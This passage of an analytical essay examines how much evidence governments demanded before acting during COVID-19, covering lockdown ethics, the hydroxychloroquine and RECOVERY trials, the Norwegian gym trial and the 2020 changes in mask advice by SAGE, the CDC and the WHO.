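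Brennan and colleagues compare the situation to a criminal trial. Imprisoning an innocent person and releasing a murderer are both grave mistakes, but courts do not treat them alike. The prosecution must prove its case, and if it cannot, the defendant goes free. Brennan and colleagues concede that someone who only counted harms would have found it as hard to justify staying open as closing down. They claim only that governments restricted basic liberties without first showing that the restrictions were justified, not that milder policies would have been better.

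This is the strongest form of the evidence-first position because it does not depend on guesses about which mistake would cost more lives. It also explains why the standard should be higher for an order to stay at home than for advice to wear a mask. But it depends on the comparison with a trial holding in an emergency, and Justice Krever had rejected the criminal standard for public health for good reason. Unlike the danger from a defendant in custody, the danger from an epidemic can double every few days while officials wait for evidence.

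White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021) develop this reply in *When is Lockdown Justified?*. They begin with the harm principle, accepted by nearly all liberals, that the state may restrict people to prevent them from harming others. Some risks to others are still allowed, such as those from driving, because drivers accept a risk from one another in return for a freedom that benefits them all. During the epidemic, elderly and sick people faced much more danger than others and gained little from the freedom to mix, because many would have felt forced to stay at home. Everyone also risked finding hospitals full. White and colleagues conclude that the state could restrict ordinary activities because they had become a danger to others.

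They then argue that urgency lowers the standard of proof. A government can normally gather more evidence before acting, but in March 2020 the delay might have made action too late. The UK's scientific advisers estimated on 18 March that the country was two to four weeks behind Italy, whose hospitals were close to collapse. White and colleagues adapt the trial analogy by comparing an initial lockdown to holding a suspect for 24 hours before bringing charges, which requires some grounds but far less than proof of guilt.

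The analogy justifies less than a government might want, because the law limits how long police may hold a suspect before they must produce evidence or let the person go, while a lockdown has no such limit unless the government sets one. White and colleagues accept much of this. They defend only the first lockdowns, and only in rich countries that could cushion the economic damage, and they say governments had to keep gathering evidence and looking for less burdensome measures. They argue for lockdowns on the ground that a government can lift them but cannot undo the effects of a late start. That is true in principle, though Martin and colleagues had reason to doubt that governments reverse themselves easily.

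Some of the dispute was about facts. Imperial College London's projections led the UK to change course, and Brennan and colleagues described them as overly pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and White compared the projections with what happened. In the scenario closest to British policy, the Imperial researchers had projected a peak demand of 4,000 intensive care beds, and at the April peak patients occupied about 3,900 in England alone. But the same researchers published other scenarios, one with a peak of 1,600, so how well the projections match depends on which scenario one picks. The modellers assumed a death rate of 0.9%, well below the 3.4% that Ioannidis had criticized.

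Brennan and colleagues made a weaker case about the harms of lockdown. They suggested that deaths linked to layoffs might already rival deaths from the virus, and cited an article on LinkedIn. Van Basshuysen and White found that even the worst scenario in that article put such deaths at 63% of projected COVID-19 deaths, and assumed 47 million unemployed Americans when the actual peak was about 23 million. In a later addendum, *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (2021), they stressed that they had not claimed lockdowns were justified, only that this argument against them failed. These corrections do not refute the moral principle, but anyone who invokes it needs good evidence about the harms of a restriction as well as its benefits.

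### Doubts recorded before the pandemic

Before 2020, public health experts who planned for influenza pandemics had repeatedly described the evidence for closures and other restrictions as poor. A 2019 WHO review rated the evidence for most such measures as very low in quality and advised against closing borders or quarantining people who had been exposed to influenza. In their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that officials set these doubts aside in 2020 without explaining why, and that too many scientists and journalists treated people who raised them as irresponsible.

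These documents undermine any claim that lockdowns were established science. They do not show that the measures were useless, and they concerned influenza, which usually passes from one person to the next faster than COVID-19 and so leaves less time for quarantine to work. The WHO's reviewers also did not require trials before every measure. They had no good evidence that masks for the public would help in a severe pandemic, but conditionally recommended them because a benefit was plausible. Planners before the pandemic openly doubted the evidence but were willing to act on some of it. Macedo and Lee's criticism applies best to officials who were still willing to act but no longer admitted the doubt.

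### Hydroxychloroquine

The use of hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and rheumatic diseases, against COVID-19 shows the risk of acting on a plausible mechanism. The drug slowed the new virus in laboratory cells, and in March 2020 French doctors reported that patients who took it cleared the virus sooner. They had treated only 26 people, had not assigned them to treatment at random, and had left six of them out of the analysis, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. President Donald Trump promoted the drug and asked what people had to lose. On 28 March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an emergency authorization that let doctors give it to hospital patients who could not join a trial.

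In Britain, researchers at the University of Oxford were already enrolling patients in RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients with COVID-19 to one of several treatments or to usual care. On 5 June, ten weeks after the American authorization, they announced that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. In the final results, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received it died within 28 days, against 25.0% of the 3,155 who did not. The risk ratio was 1.09 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). That interval rules out any reduction in deaths greater than about 3%, which makes this a more informative null result than the early mask trials could produce. Among patients not yet on a ventilator, those who took the drug were somewhat more likely to need one or die. The FDA revoked its authorization on 15 June.

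In *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, a letter opposing mask mandates, the American physician Matthews (2021) argued that leading scientists had wisely insisted on waiting for trials of hydroxychloroquine but had not asked the same of masks. The letter leaves out the FDA, which did not wait for trials of the drug. Even so, the comparison is uncomfortable for the precautionary side. Supporters of the drug, like supporters of masks, could point to a laboratory mechanism, encouraging observations, an emergency and the claim that there was little to lose. Only the claim about having little to lose differs much between the two cases, because hydroxychloroquine can disturb the rhythm of the heart and doctors were giving it to very sick people, while the known harms of a cloth mask are minor.

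RECOVERY is also the best evidence that requiring trials need not cause a long delay. Its organizers kept the procedure simple enough for busy hospitals and ran the trial throughout a single national health service. In the same month they showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among ventilated patients by about a third. If doctors had given every patient whichever drug seemed promising, they might not have learned either result.

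Masks are harder to test at that speed. About a quarter of RECOVERY's patients died within four weeks, so there were over 1,200 deaths to compare among fewer than 5,000 people. In the worked example at the start, a trial needed nearly 22,000 participants because so few people caught the disease. To measure source control, researchers would have to assign whole villages or neighbourhoods instead of individuals, which requires still more people. These obstacles explain why a mask trial would have taken longer than ten weeks, but not why so few researchers had started one by July.

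### Trials for vaccines in 2025

The demand for trials became American policy on vaccines in May 2025, when Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its vaccine division, set out a new standard in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For people aged 65 and over, and for younger people with a condition that raises their risk, the agency would continue to accept evidence that an updated COVID-19 vaccine produced enough antibodies. For healthy people between six months and 64 years old, it would generally expect a randomized trial showing that the vaccine prevented illness. Makary and Prasad argued that nobody knew whether a healthy person who had already had several doses and several infections gained much from another dose, and that many European countries already offered boosters mainly to older and vulnerable people.

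Critics objected that large trials had established the vaccines' benefit in 2020 and that observational studies had tracked it since. They doubted it was ethical to give volunteers a placebo instead of a vaccine known to work. The virus also changes so quickly that a vaccine might be out of date before its trial finished. Healthy people who live with a frail relative might want the vaccine too, and a licence that excluded them could make it harder for them to get. In August 2025 the FDA approved that season's vaccines on the new terms, for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at higher risk.

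By 2025 most people had some immunity, so waiting for a trial did much less harm than it had in the first weeks of the epidemic, which favours Makary and Prasad. But the vaccines, unlike the restrictions disputed in 2020, were voluntary for most people, so the argument from liberty counts against the FDA's policy. Brennan and colleagues wanted proof from a government before it restricted what people could do, and the policy made it harder for healthy people to choose a vaccine until there was proof.

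## The case for weighing all the evidence and testing while acting

The doctors who ran the RECOVERY trial treated their patients while finding out which treatments worked. Some epidemiologists and philosophers thought governments could do much the same with masks, distancing and closures. They wanted officials to judge a measure on every kind of evidence available, adopt it if the balance was favourable, and introduce it in a way that would show whether it worked.

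### Two schools of epidemiology

In May 2020 the American magazine Boston Review published an exchange on how scientists should judge evidence in a pandemic. The philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller began it on 5 May with *Models v. Evidence*, which contrasted two traditions. Infectious disease epidemiologists, Fuller wrote, work closely with public health agencies, and their computer simulations of the epidemic had helped persuade governments to close borders, schools and businesses. Clinical epidemiologists usually advise doctors about treatments, and several of them asked what evidence supported the models. Fuller's main example was Ioannidis, who had complained that the studies behind distancing and similar measures were not randomized and were prone to bias. Fuller noted that a newer review specific to COVID-19 also rated such evidence as low or very low in quality, but its reviewers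 still supported quarantine.

Fuller thought a government needed both ways of thinking and recommended "acting with one hand while collecting more information with the other," in a passage that Dinerstein (2020) quoted with approval in *Coronavirus*.

Lipsitch replied on 12 May and rejected the compromise. He argued that infectious disease epidemiologists already used randomized trials where they existed, along with household studies, antibody tests, viral genetics and the history of earlier epidemics. He saw no benefit in combining that approach with one that admitted only some of the evidence. Asking for a trial before prescribing a heart drug is a good rule in medicine, but he considered it a specialist's habit, not a principle for all of science.

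Lipsitch thought the two schools' real disagreement was about when to act. He cited two epidemiologists from the clinical tradition, Dimitrios Trichopoulos and Hans-Olov Adami, who in 2001 had advised against regulating mobile phones on weak evidence that they caused brain cancer. They had also written that no precaution against an infectious agent could be excessive. Lipsitch found that overstated, but he agreed that the decision should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. He also wanted rigorous studies of the most burdensome measures.

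Ioannidis answered on 26 May, in *The Totality of the Evidence* (2020), that he had never opposed early action. If 50 million people might die, he wrote, "shutting the world for a month or two is nothing." He had doubted the figures, reasoning that a virus that killed one person in thirty and infected almost everyone should have killed far more people in China and perhaps millions worldwide by mid-March. This is a fair argument against the death rate of one in thirty, but a poor one that the virus would not spread widely, because China had restricted movement and most other countries were only weeks into their epidemics.

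In an interview with The Health Care Blog, Ioannidis said that governments could make policy on imperfect information while gathering more, and should treat a lockdown as provisional. Lipsitch would not have disagreed. They disagreed more about which studies should count, which matters most for measures like masks, where the trials were inconclusive and much of the other evidence was favourable.

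### Combining different kinds of study

Pearce and Vandenbroucke argue that scientists once took for granted that they should consider all reasonable evidence about what causes a disease. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for such judgements, including the strength of the association, whether the supposed cause comes before the effect, whether a larger dose has a larger effect, and whether experiments agree. Hill did not think any one of them essential. Since the 1970s the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, has classified suspected causes of cancer by combining studies of people, animals and biological mechanisms. It has little alternative, because nobody can randomly assign people to decades of exposure to a suspected carcinogen.

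How reviewers weigh evidence can change their conclusions. One group used the GRADE scoring system to assess whether red and processed meat are harmful. They excluded nearly all the observational studies, which left two trials with short follow-up and an uncertain difference between the participants' diets. An IARC group considered all the evidence and found it convincing that processed meat causes bowel cancer, and judged a link probable for red meat.

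Pearce and Vandenbroucke also recommend triangulation, which means comparing studies whose errors should point in opposite directions. Suppose one survey compares people who choose to wear masks with people who don't. The wearers are probably more careful in other ways, so the survey will exaggerate the benefit. Another study compares towns with and without mask requirements, but the towns that required masks did so because they already had bad outbreaks, so this study will understate the benefit. If both studies find fewer infections with masks, neither error can explain both results. A conventional pooled analysis instead combines studies that are as similar as possible, and if they share a flaw, pooling makes the flawed answer look more precise.

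Pearce and Vandenbroucke credit trials of dexamethasone, chloroquine and vaccines with a crucial role. But they write that for many questions about curbing the epidemic, trials were "neither possible, nor required", and give masks as an example. Their claim that trials were not possible is too strong, since researchers had registered trials of masks by July 2020.

### Association and mechanism

The philosopher Jon Williamson and several collaborators have a more exact account of how different kinds of evidence fit together, called Evidential Pluralism. In *Protocol*, Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025) apply it in their plan for a new review of masks, which Williamson leads. They argue that to establish that one thing causes another, a researcher must establish that the two are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. A correlation alone may have some other cause, and a mechanism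 alone may be too weak to matter.

Evidential Pluralism allows a treatment to be used before anyone knows how it works. When a large, well-run trial finds a correlation, bias is an unlikely explanation for it, which is indirect evidence that some mechanism exists. A well-established mechanism can in turn make a correlation more credible when the trials are too small to settle the matter. Evidence about mechanisms can also count against a measure if researchers look for a necessary step and do not find it.

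Masks are an example of how this might work. Emission studies measure how much virus infected people breathe out and the size of the particles that carry it. For COVID-19, most of the virus was in particles smaller than five microns, so filtration tests should use particles of that size, because a fabric that stops large droplets may let small ones through. Outbreak studies add evidence that laboratories can't provide about how people actually caught the disease. If people on the far side of a room fell ill, floating particles probably infected them, and the filtration result for small particles is the one that matters. If people wearing masks fell ill less often, that correlation is also evidence that masks work, though weak, because the wearers may have differed from the others in other ways.

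Suppose, with invented figures, that the fabric stops 80% of the small particles and that risk falls in proportion to the virus inhaled. The chain from filter to infection can then weaken in three places:

- **Fit:** if a quarter of each breath leaks around the edges, the mask stops only 60% of the particles.
- **Wear:** if people wear the mask for half of their contacts in public, it prevents 30% of the infections they would have caught there.
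- **Exposure at home:** if half of all infections happen at home, where nobody wears a mask, it prevents 15% of the total.

A mask with an 80% filter would therefore reduce infections by 15%. If 2% of people without masks caught the disease during the trial, as in the opening example, the trial would need nearly 32,000 people in each group to detect that reduction four times in five.

The calculation also shows which improvements would be worth making. A better fabric that stopped 95% of particles would raise the reduction only from 15% to 18%, while persuading people to wear the original mask for nine contacts in ten would raise it to 27%. If everyone wore the original mask for half of their contacts, and it blocked as much virus going out as coming in, infections would fall by about a quarter. A trial that assigned masks to individuals would not measure the extra benefit of blocking outgoing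 virus.

Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues point out that some trials with poor compliance did not distinguish advice to wear a mask from wearing one. Hospital staff in trials may also have caught infections outside work, which would hide any advantage of respirators over surgical masks. A government considering a mandate needs to know both whether masks block the virus, which is a question for physicists and engineers, and whether a legal requirement gets people to wear them, which is mostly a question for social scientists.

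### Whether flexible weighing proves too much

Reviewers who can weight each study as they see fit can often reach the answer they wanted from the start. The ranking of evidence was meant to prevent this. Reviewers who commit in advance to counting only randomized trials must report the results even if they dislike them.

Greenhalgh has compared reviewing mechanistic evidence to building a dry stone wall, in which the builder chooses each stone to fill a particular gap. A sceptic could reply that a reviewer who chooses evidence this way has already decided on the conclusion. Greenhalgh reported that an earlier review of this kind, written with colleagues, had found no evidence against masks, but conceded that it had not systematically examined the evidence for and against rival hypotheses. Reviewers using the two methods have since reached opposite conclusions about masks.

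Relying on mechanisms can make the problem worse, because any weak link in the causal chain can be used to excuse a disappointing trial. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues write that the main role of mechanistic evidence about masks would be to explain why they might be expected to work and suggest why they might work less well in some settings. That leaves little room for concluding that masks don't work. Greenhalgh and colleagues also list many common flaws of trials and conclude that all of them lead researchers to underestimate the effect. But chance differences between groups can favour either side, and people who know they are wearing a mask may report fewer symptoms.

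Hydroxychloroquine is an awkward case for Evidential Pluralism, because in March 2020 there seemed to be evidence of both a mechanism and a correlation. Williamson could fairly answer that the small French study was too flawed to establish a correlation. But this answer relies on reviewers to recognize a bad study during an emergency, when many people hope its findings are right.

Pearce and Vandenbroucke reply that judgement is unavoidable. Scientists argue about whether to believe trials that drug companies run on their own products, and the decision to exclude observational studies largely determined the result on meat. Strict rules can also suit people who want a particular answer. An appointee to an air-quality committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted it to stop weighing all the evidence and rely on intervention studies, which would exclude many studies of pollution's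 effects. Pearce and Vandenbroucke suggest that regulators like scoring systems partly because a clear record of how they reached a decision helps them in court. They do not claim that industry is behind the new methods.

This reply shows that ranking evidence still requires judgement, but it does not show that open weighing restrains judgement equally well. Reviewers need to commit to their judgements before they see the results. Pearce and Vandenbroucke endorse a procedure from the epidemiologist David Savitz and colleagues, in which reviewers name the few biases most likely to matter, sort the studies by how well they dealt with each one, and check whether the results differ between the groups. For example, careless records of who wore a mask usually make masks look less effective than they are. If studies with careless records find a benefit and studies with careful records find a larger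 one, poor record-keeping cannot explain the benefit.

Williamson's team has registered its plan, and two reviewers will select the studies independently. But they will sample studies by how much each is likely to contribute, which leaves them a lot of discretion. Better data would leave less to argue about, and a government can collect them while it acts.

### Introducing a measure in random order

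Governments can seldom introduce a measure everywhere at once. Suppose a government has enough masks to supply 10 of its 40 districts every two weeks. If it draws lots for the order, it can compare infections in districts that have masks with infections in those still waiting, and every district has masks after six weeks. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. Drawing lots doesn't lengthen the average wait, because the supply of masks already limits how quickly districts can get them.

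Districts have to be compared within the same week, since an epidemic can rise or fall everywhere for other reasons. Travel between districts blurs the difference, as does the delay between infection and diagnosis if the steps are short. The design is harder to justify when a government could act everywhere at once, because it must then withhold a possibly useful measure from some people to learn whether it works. The same lottery can be used to lift restrictions, as researchers proposed for schools.

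Researchers in Norway tried a version of testing while acting with gyms, which the government had closed nationwide on 12 March 2020. Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway*, emailed almost 67,000 members of five Oslo gyms in May and enrolled 3,764 adults under 65 who had no condition that put them at high risk. They randomly assigned 1,896 to use their gym from 22 May, while the other 1,868 had to wait. Gym users had to stay one metre apart, or two during intense exercise, and clean the equipment after use, but they did not have to wear masks. About two weeks later, everyone received a kit for taking swabs. The researchers were collecting swabs on 8 June, less than four weeks after registering the trial on 13 May.

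Of the 3,016 people who returned swabs, one tested positive. That person was in the group with access to the gym, but had not gone there before the day of the test and worked with two people who had recently tested positive. Nobody in either group went to hospital with COVID-19.

This evidence that gyms were safe was weaker than it seemed. The researchers had expected about 1% of each group to be infected, and had decided in advance to accept gyms as safe if access raised the infection rate by less than one percentage point. But Oslo, a city of about 690,000, recorded only 105 new cases in the first two weeks of the trial. If the risk without going to a gym was one in 3,000 and gyms multiplied it by ten, the infection rate would have risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and gyms would still have met the researchers' standard for safety.

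Antibody tests a month after the start gave an odder result. Only 0.8% of the people with access to a gym had antibodies, against 2.4% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Helsingen and colleagues suggested that people without access might have exercised in less controlled places. But no one without access had tested positive for the virus in June, so most of those with antibodies had probably caught it before the trial or had false positive results. The researchers could not check, because they had not tested for antibodies at the start.

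According to the American Spa trade magazine report *Norwegian Study Found No Gym Goers Contracted COVID-19 From Gym Use*, the government reopened gyms on 15 June because of the trial. If so, ministers had only the swab results, because the researchers did not send out the antibody kits until 24 June. A 25 June preprint concluded that gyms with these precautions were safe. The final paper limited that conclusion to places with little infection and people without high-risk conditions.

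Four biostatisticians, led by Morten Valberg, criticized the trial for its low infection rate, its dropouts and the difficulty of applying its results elsewhere. Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to: Letter to the Editor*, answered that infection had been common enough for the government to close gyms by emergency law, so it was common enough to justify a trial of reopening them. This is a good answer for the decision in June 2020. For a winter with far more infection, the government would have needed to repeat the trial.

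## Masks: did the demand for trials cause the delay?

Norway reopened its gyms after a trial, but governments in Europe and North America began recommending masks to the public in the spring and summer of 2020, before any trial of masks against COVID-19 had reported. Several of those governments, and the WHO, had earlier refused to do so, partly because there were no such trials. Officials also gave other reasons at the time, and some of those better explain when the advice changed.

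### The advice from February to July 2020

Greenhalgh and colleagues attribute the East Asian habit of wearing masks in public partly to air pollution and perhaps to earlier outbreaks of SARS and the related disease MERS. The Czech Republic had no such habit, but its government made masks compulsory in public in March 2020.

On 3 February the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG), a committee of scientists that advises the UK government, recommended surgical masks for people with symptoms, to protect their households. It found little evidence to support healthy people wearing masks at home, according to minutes that the journalist John Connolly quoted in The Spectator.

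The CDC began recommending cloth face coverings on 4 April. Two days later, the WHO maintained its advice that healthy members of the public did not need masks and warned that widespread use carried serious risks.

In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, discussed masks on 14 and 16 April. On 21 April it advised that there was enough evidence to recommend cloth masks for short periods in enclosed spaces where people could not keep their distance. The government gave people in England that advice on 11 May (Horti, 2020, *Government publishes full guidance for leaving lockdown*). It made face coverings compulsory on public transport on 15 June and in shops on 24 July.

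On 5 June the WHO changed its position and advised governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading and people could not stay apart, such as on buses and in crowded shops.

### The reasons officials gave

The lack of trials was a prominent reason for the delay. In April, the WHO said there was "currently no evidence" that masks protected healthy people in the community. NERVTAG (2020) quoted this in a paper for SAGE on 13 April, which contains the fullest official account of the evidence from that month. One pooled analysis of trials among the general public gave a risk ratio of 0.93 for influenza-like illness, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.05. Another review, not restricted to trials, found that the odds of infection were 47% lower among mask wearers who were not health workers. NERVTAG recognized that the reviews' findings differed largely because only some combined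 trials with observational studies. It decided that the observational studies were too biased to rely on and that the evidence was insufficient to recommend masks for everyone.

NERVTAG also made the mistake that Altman and Bland had warned about. It wrote that trials had not shown a protective effect and that many participants had not worn their masks. But in a table of options for ministers, it listed "Evidence of lack of effectiveness" as a drawback of universal masks. The trials had not established that masks were ineffective. Three days later SAGE had an options paper, *Wearing facemasks in a community setting* (2020), which correctly called the trials inconclusive but reprinted NERVTAG's table in an annex.

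NERVTAG's other main concern was supply. It expected widespread use by the public to make it much harder for the National Health Service (NHS) to buy masks for its staff. In the same table, NERVTAG considered masks for everyone and masks only for vulnerable people during short periods of unavoidable close contact. It had no evidence of effectiveness for either policy, yet it recommended masks for vulnerable people and only permitted them for everyone else. Supply was the only drawback it listed for the wider policy and not for the narrower one, which suggests that supply was an important reason for the difference, though vulnerable people also had more to gain. If NERVTAG had insisted on trials, it would have recommended neither policy.

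SAGE took a similar view of supply. According to the *SAGE 26 minutes* (2020), from 16 April, its members thought public demand would cause "a net increase in risk" if it threatened hospital and care home stocks.

The fear that masks would give people a false sense of security influenced the British advice less than its prominence in the public debate suggests. NERVTAG wrote that it had no direct evidence that masks would make people careless, and that a public information campaign might prevent this. The *SAGE 25 minutes* (2020), from 14 April, record a similar doubt about whether evidence on such drawbacks applied to the pandemic. SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists, then prepared a paper for SAGE on the likely effects of recommending masks, *The use of facemasks in a community setting* (2020). SAGE concluded on 21 April that some people with symptoms might go out in a mask instead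 of staying at home, but that masks might also remind others to keep apart.

Doubt about spread by people without symptoms was more important than the demand for trials. If only people who feel ill infect others, they should stay at home, and nobody else needs to wear a mask for source control. NERVTAG accepted that up to 40% of a person's infectiousness might come before symptoms began. But it thought people without symptoms probably released much less virus, and nobody knew how well masks worked on such people. SAGE saw the release of virus by people without symptoms as the fundamental difference between COVID-19 and the diseases in the earlier trials.

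SAGE had another reason to wait, unrelated to trials. Its members agreed on 16 April that new advice on masks would matter only when the government began to relax distancing, and was "not relevant to the current situation". The options paper suggested that masks could help keep the epidemic shrinking while shops, workplaces and schools reopened, especially if contact tracing was not yet ready. This explains why the advice for England appeared in the plan for leaving lockdown. It is a weaker reason for not giving advice sooner, because people were still using buses and buying food in April.

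### What changed the advice

The CDC explained its reversal by citing recent studies showing that a significant portion of infected people had no symptoms and that others could infect people before symptoms appeared. These studies did not test masks. The White House's science office asked a group of academics how well fabric masks worked, but their answer, *Rapid expert consultation on the effectiveness of fabric masks* (2020), is dated 8 April, four days after the CDC acted.

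Recommending cloth masks also avoided worsening the shortage of medical masks. The CDC told Americans not to use masks meant for health workers, and a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, gave the shortage as the reason for choosing cloth.

SAGE's opinion of the evidence hardly changed before its own reversal. On 14 April its members called the evidence weak but "probably marginally in favour of a small effect", and on 16 April they again called it weak but marginally positive. The *SAGE 27 minutes* (2020), from 21 April, repeat this judgement and add that the effect was "likely to be small but not zero". At a later meeting, SAGE clarified its advice by inserting a warning into these minutes that it would be unreasonable to claim a large benefit.

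No trial had reported in that week, but SAGE had begun to consider a different policy. NERVTAG had mostly discussed surgical masks worn during a lockdown. By 21 April SAGE was considering cloth masks worn on buses and in crowded shops as restrictions eased. The options paper had proposed cloth because of the supply problem. SAGE recommended cloth masks "as a precautionary measure", but insisted that the policy must not reduce the supply of masks to health and social care. On the same day two modellers, Kucharski and Edmunds (2020), tried to estimate the effect on transmission in *The possible impact of mask wearing outside the home*. They had only laboratory measurements of how masks block exhaled particles and epidemiological studies of who became infected.

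The WHO went further than SAGE in stating how little direct evidence it had. In WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), published on 5 June, its experts acknowledged that no study of COVID-19 had tested masks on healthy people in the community. They described older trials in American university residences, where masks may have reduced influenza-like illness but did not reduce laboratory-confirmed influenza. They gave four reasons for changing the advice anyway:

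- studies of transmission by people without symptoms;
- a growing number of observational studies of public mask-wearing in several countries;
- people's own values and preferences;
- the difficulty of keeping a distance in many places.

The studies of transmission were not conclusive either. In one Chinese study, nine of 63 infected people without symptoms had passed the virus on. In another, nine such people had infected none of their 91 contacts. The WHO still believed people with symptoms caused most infections. It had therefore changed its position by accepting weaker evidence than it seemed to want in April, rather than by finding strong evidence of another kind.

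In a clearer example from the same guidance, the WHO's experts advised health workers in areas where the virus was spreading to wear medical masks throughout their shifts, although nobody had studied whether this worked. They reasoned that the wish to prevent infections among staff and patients might outweigh both the discomfort and the lack of evidence. Greenhalgh and colleagues had made the same precautionary argument for mask-wearing by the public two months earlier.

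Greenhalgh joined a WHO committee on the behavioural effects of masks that spring, and told the magazine *Science* that its members "did not appear to understand the full evidence base". Her recollection may be right, but she had been campaigning for masks. The article, *Act Now, Wait for Perfect Evidence Later* (2020), also dates the CDC's change of advice to early June, two months too late, which is a reason to prefer documents from the time.

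Trials therefore did not cause any of these three reversals. If the CDC, SAGE and the WHO had been unwilling to act without a trial, they would have kept their earlier advice through the summer. They may still have asked for too much evidence in the preceding weeks. The WHO's change in particular suggests that it could have recommended masks in April, since the trial evidence was no better in June.

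### Different decisions on the same evidence

Governments with access to the same studies made very different decisions. NERVTAG cited a comparison of 49 countries, eight of which were already advising people to wear masks in public: China, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Those eight had fewer diagnosed cases per person, after adjustment for how long the epidemic had lasted and the amount of testing. NERVTAG gave this little weight because the researchers had not adjusted for other control measures. That was a reasonable criticism of the study as evidence that masks worked, but it does not explain why those eight governments had been willing to act and the British government had not.

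The four governments of the United Kingdom also differed on face coverings, although scientists from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland attended the SAGE meeting of 21 April. England made them compulsory on public transport on 15 June. Scotland followed a week later (BBC, *Face coverings compulsory on public transport*, 2020), but required them in shops on 10 July, two weeks before England. In Wales they were still voluntary on 9 June (*3 Layer Face Coverings Recommended, But Not Mandatory*, 2020). The governments had shared their scientific advice, so the differences must have come mostly from how ministers judged it, from politics or from local conditions.

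Such comparisons show that governments could adopt masks on the evidence they had, but cannot by themselves show whether the slower governments demanded more evidence, had fewer masks or expected more resistance. Greenhalgh credits Asian governments with applying the precautionary principle, but where people already wore masks, officials had little to decide and nobody to persuade. The Czech mandate, though only one case, is better evidence that a government could choose precaution, because habit cannot explain it.

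Ireland's mask advice shows the separate effects of evidence and supply. The government's expert group advised against cloth masks because it doubted that they worked and thought they might do harm. It recommended medical masks instead for buses, trains and shops. According to The Irish Times' *Government was advised against recommending cloth face masks*, the advice changed because of concern about the supply of medical masks for health workers. The government still recommended masks, but the shortage led it to recommend cloth ones, which its experts thought were worse.

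### Greenhalgh's seven reasons

In July 2021, when the UK government was about to end compulsory masks in England, Greenhalgh published a list of seven mistakes in Western mask policy. She wrote that Western governments had ignored Asia, waited for perfect evidence, exaggerated speculative harms, overvalued randomized trials, undervalued mechanistic evidence, denied airborne spread and withdrawn mask rules too early.

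Shortages are not on the list, although Greenhalgh and colleagues had discussed them in April 2020 as one of the four main grounds for opposing masks. They are prominent in NERVTAG's paper, the minutes of two SAGE meetings and the Irish decision. Leaving shortages out makes the demand for evidence look more important than it was.

Withdrawing the rules too early cannot explain why they came late. The denial of airborne spread also explains the delay poorly, because a belief in large droplets should have made officials more willing to recommend cloth, which stops large droplets better than small ones. The denial probably mainly affected the quality of masks and hospital precautions.

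The charge that British advisers ignored Asia is partly right. Greenhalgh points to early studies in which countries that required masks within 30 days of their first case had far fewer cases than those that waited more than 100 days. Governments that acted quickly on masks probably acted quickly in other ways too, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of masks. But the advisers could have asked why so many governments had acted without waiting for trials, and their April papers contain little about that.

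The charge of exaggerating the harms of masks fits the WHO's April advice better than it fits the British papers. NERVTAG and SAGE mentioned possible harms but said that direct evidence for them was lacking, and did not rest their case on them. However, they still counted unproven harms against masks while treating the lack of proof of benefit as a serious objection, so they applied the burden of proof unevenly.

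The remaining three reasons together make up the claim that demands for proof caused the delay. Greenhalgh considers trials of source control infeasible because a whole town would have to agree to repeated tests. She adds that trials miss the way small effects accumulate. If masks cut transmission by 10%, new cases after seven rounds would be less than half what they would have been without masks. To detect a 10% cut in individual risk, a trial like the one in the opening example would need about 73,000 people in each group.

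This is a strong argument for not waiting, but it is less clear that officials undervalued the mechanistic evidence. NERVTAG described an experiment on people with ordinary coronavirus colds, which found virus in fine particles in the breath of four of ten people without masks and none of eleven wearing surgical masks. NERVTAG accepted that masks might reduce transmission from people with symptoms, but noted that the studies involved very few patients. SAGE also accepted that there was mechanistic evidence for source control, but noted that trials in other diseases had not found the expected benefit in practice, and judged that the effect was small but positive. The trials made SAGE less optimistic about masks on 14 April, but it still recommended them a week later.

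### How much of the delay the demand for trials explains

The shortage was an obstacle to public use of surgical masks, which had better evidence but were needed in hospitals. For cloth masks, the obstacle was the demand for evidence. Anyone could make one, but no trial had tested them on the public, and the one trial in hospitals was discouraging. Among its 1,607 health workers, those with cloth masks were 13 times as likely to get an influenza-like illness as those with medical masks. The confidence interval ran from 1.69 to about 100, so the size of the difference was very uncertain, but the result still gave a committee that prioritized trials a reason to hesitate over cloth.

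Officials could have offered surgical masks for use on buses and in shops, as the Irish experts wanted, if there had been enough of them. They could also have recommended cloth in March, when the Czech government required people to cover their faces, if they had accepted a lower standard of evidence. The shortage is therefore an incomplete explanation too, because it explains why officials did not want people buying surgical masks but not why they didn't recommend cloth, which was available all along.

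In Britain, the dates give a rough limit on how much delay the demand for trials caused. SAGE recommended cloth masks 17 days after the CDC and about a month after the Czech mandate. Some of that gap was due to the demand for better evidence, and some to supply and the belief that masks would add little during a lockdown. After SAGE's recommendation, the government took 20 days to advise the public to wear face coverings, 55 to require them on public transport and 94 to require them in shops. SAGE had already accepted the case for masks in such places, so a refusal to act without trials does not explain most of this longer delay. Non-essential shops were also closed until mid-June.

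Doubts about the evidence may still have made ministers slower to turn advice into law. When England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, announced the advice in May, he spoke of limited evidence for a "modest effect", according to PoliticsHome's *Public told to use face coverings in enclosed public areas*. Science's profile of Greenhalgh reported that the government followed the lead of scientists who objected that month to a Royal Society report in favour of masks, and declined to require the general public to wear them. But a small benefit would have been a reason to hesitate over a legal requirement even if a trial had measured it.

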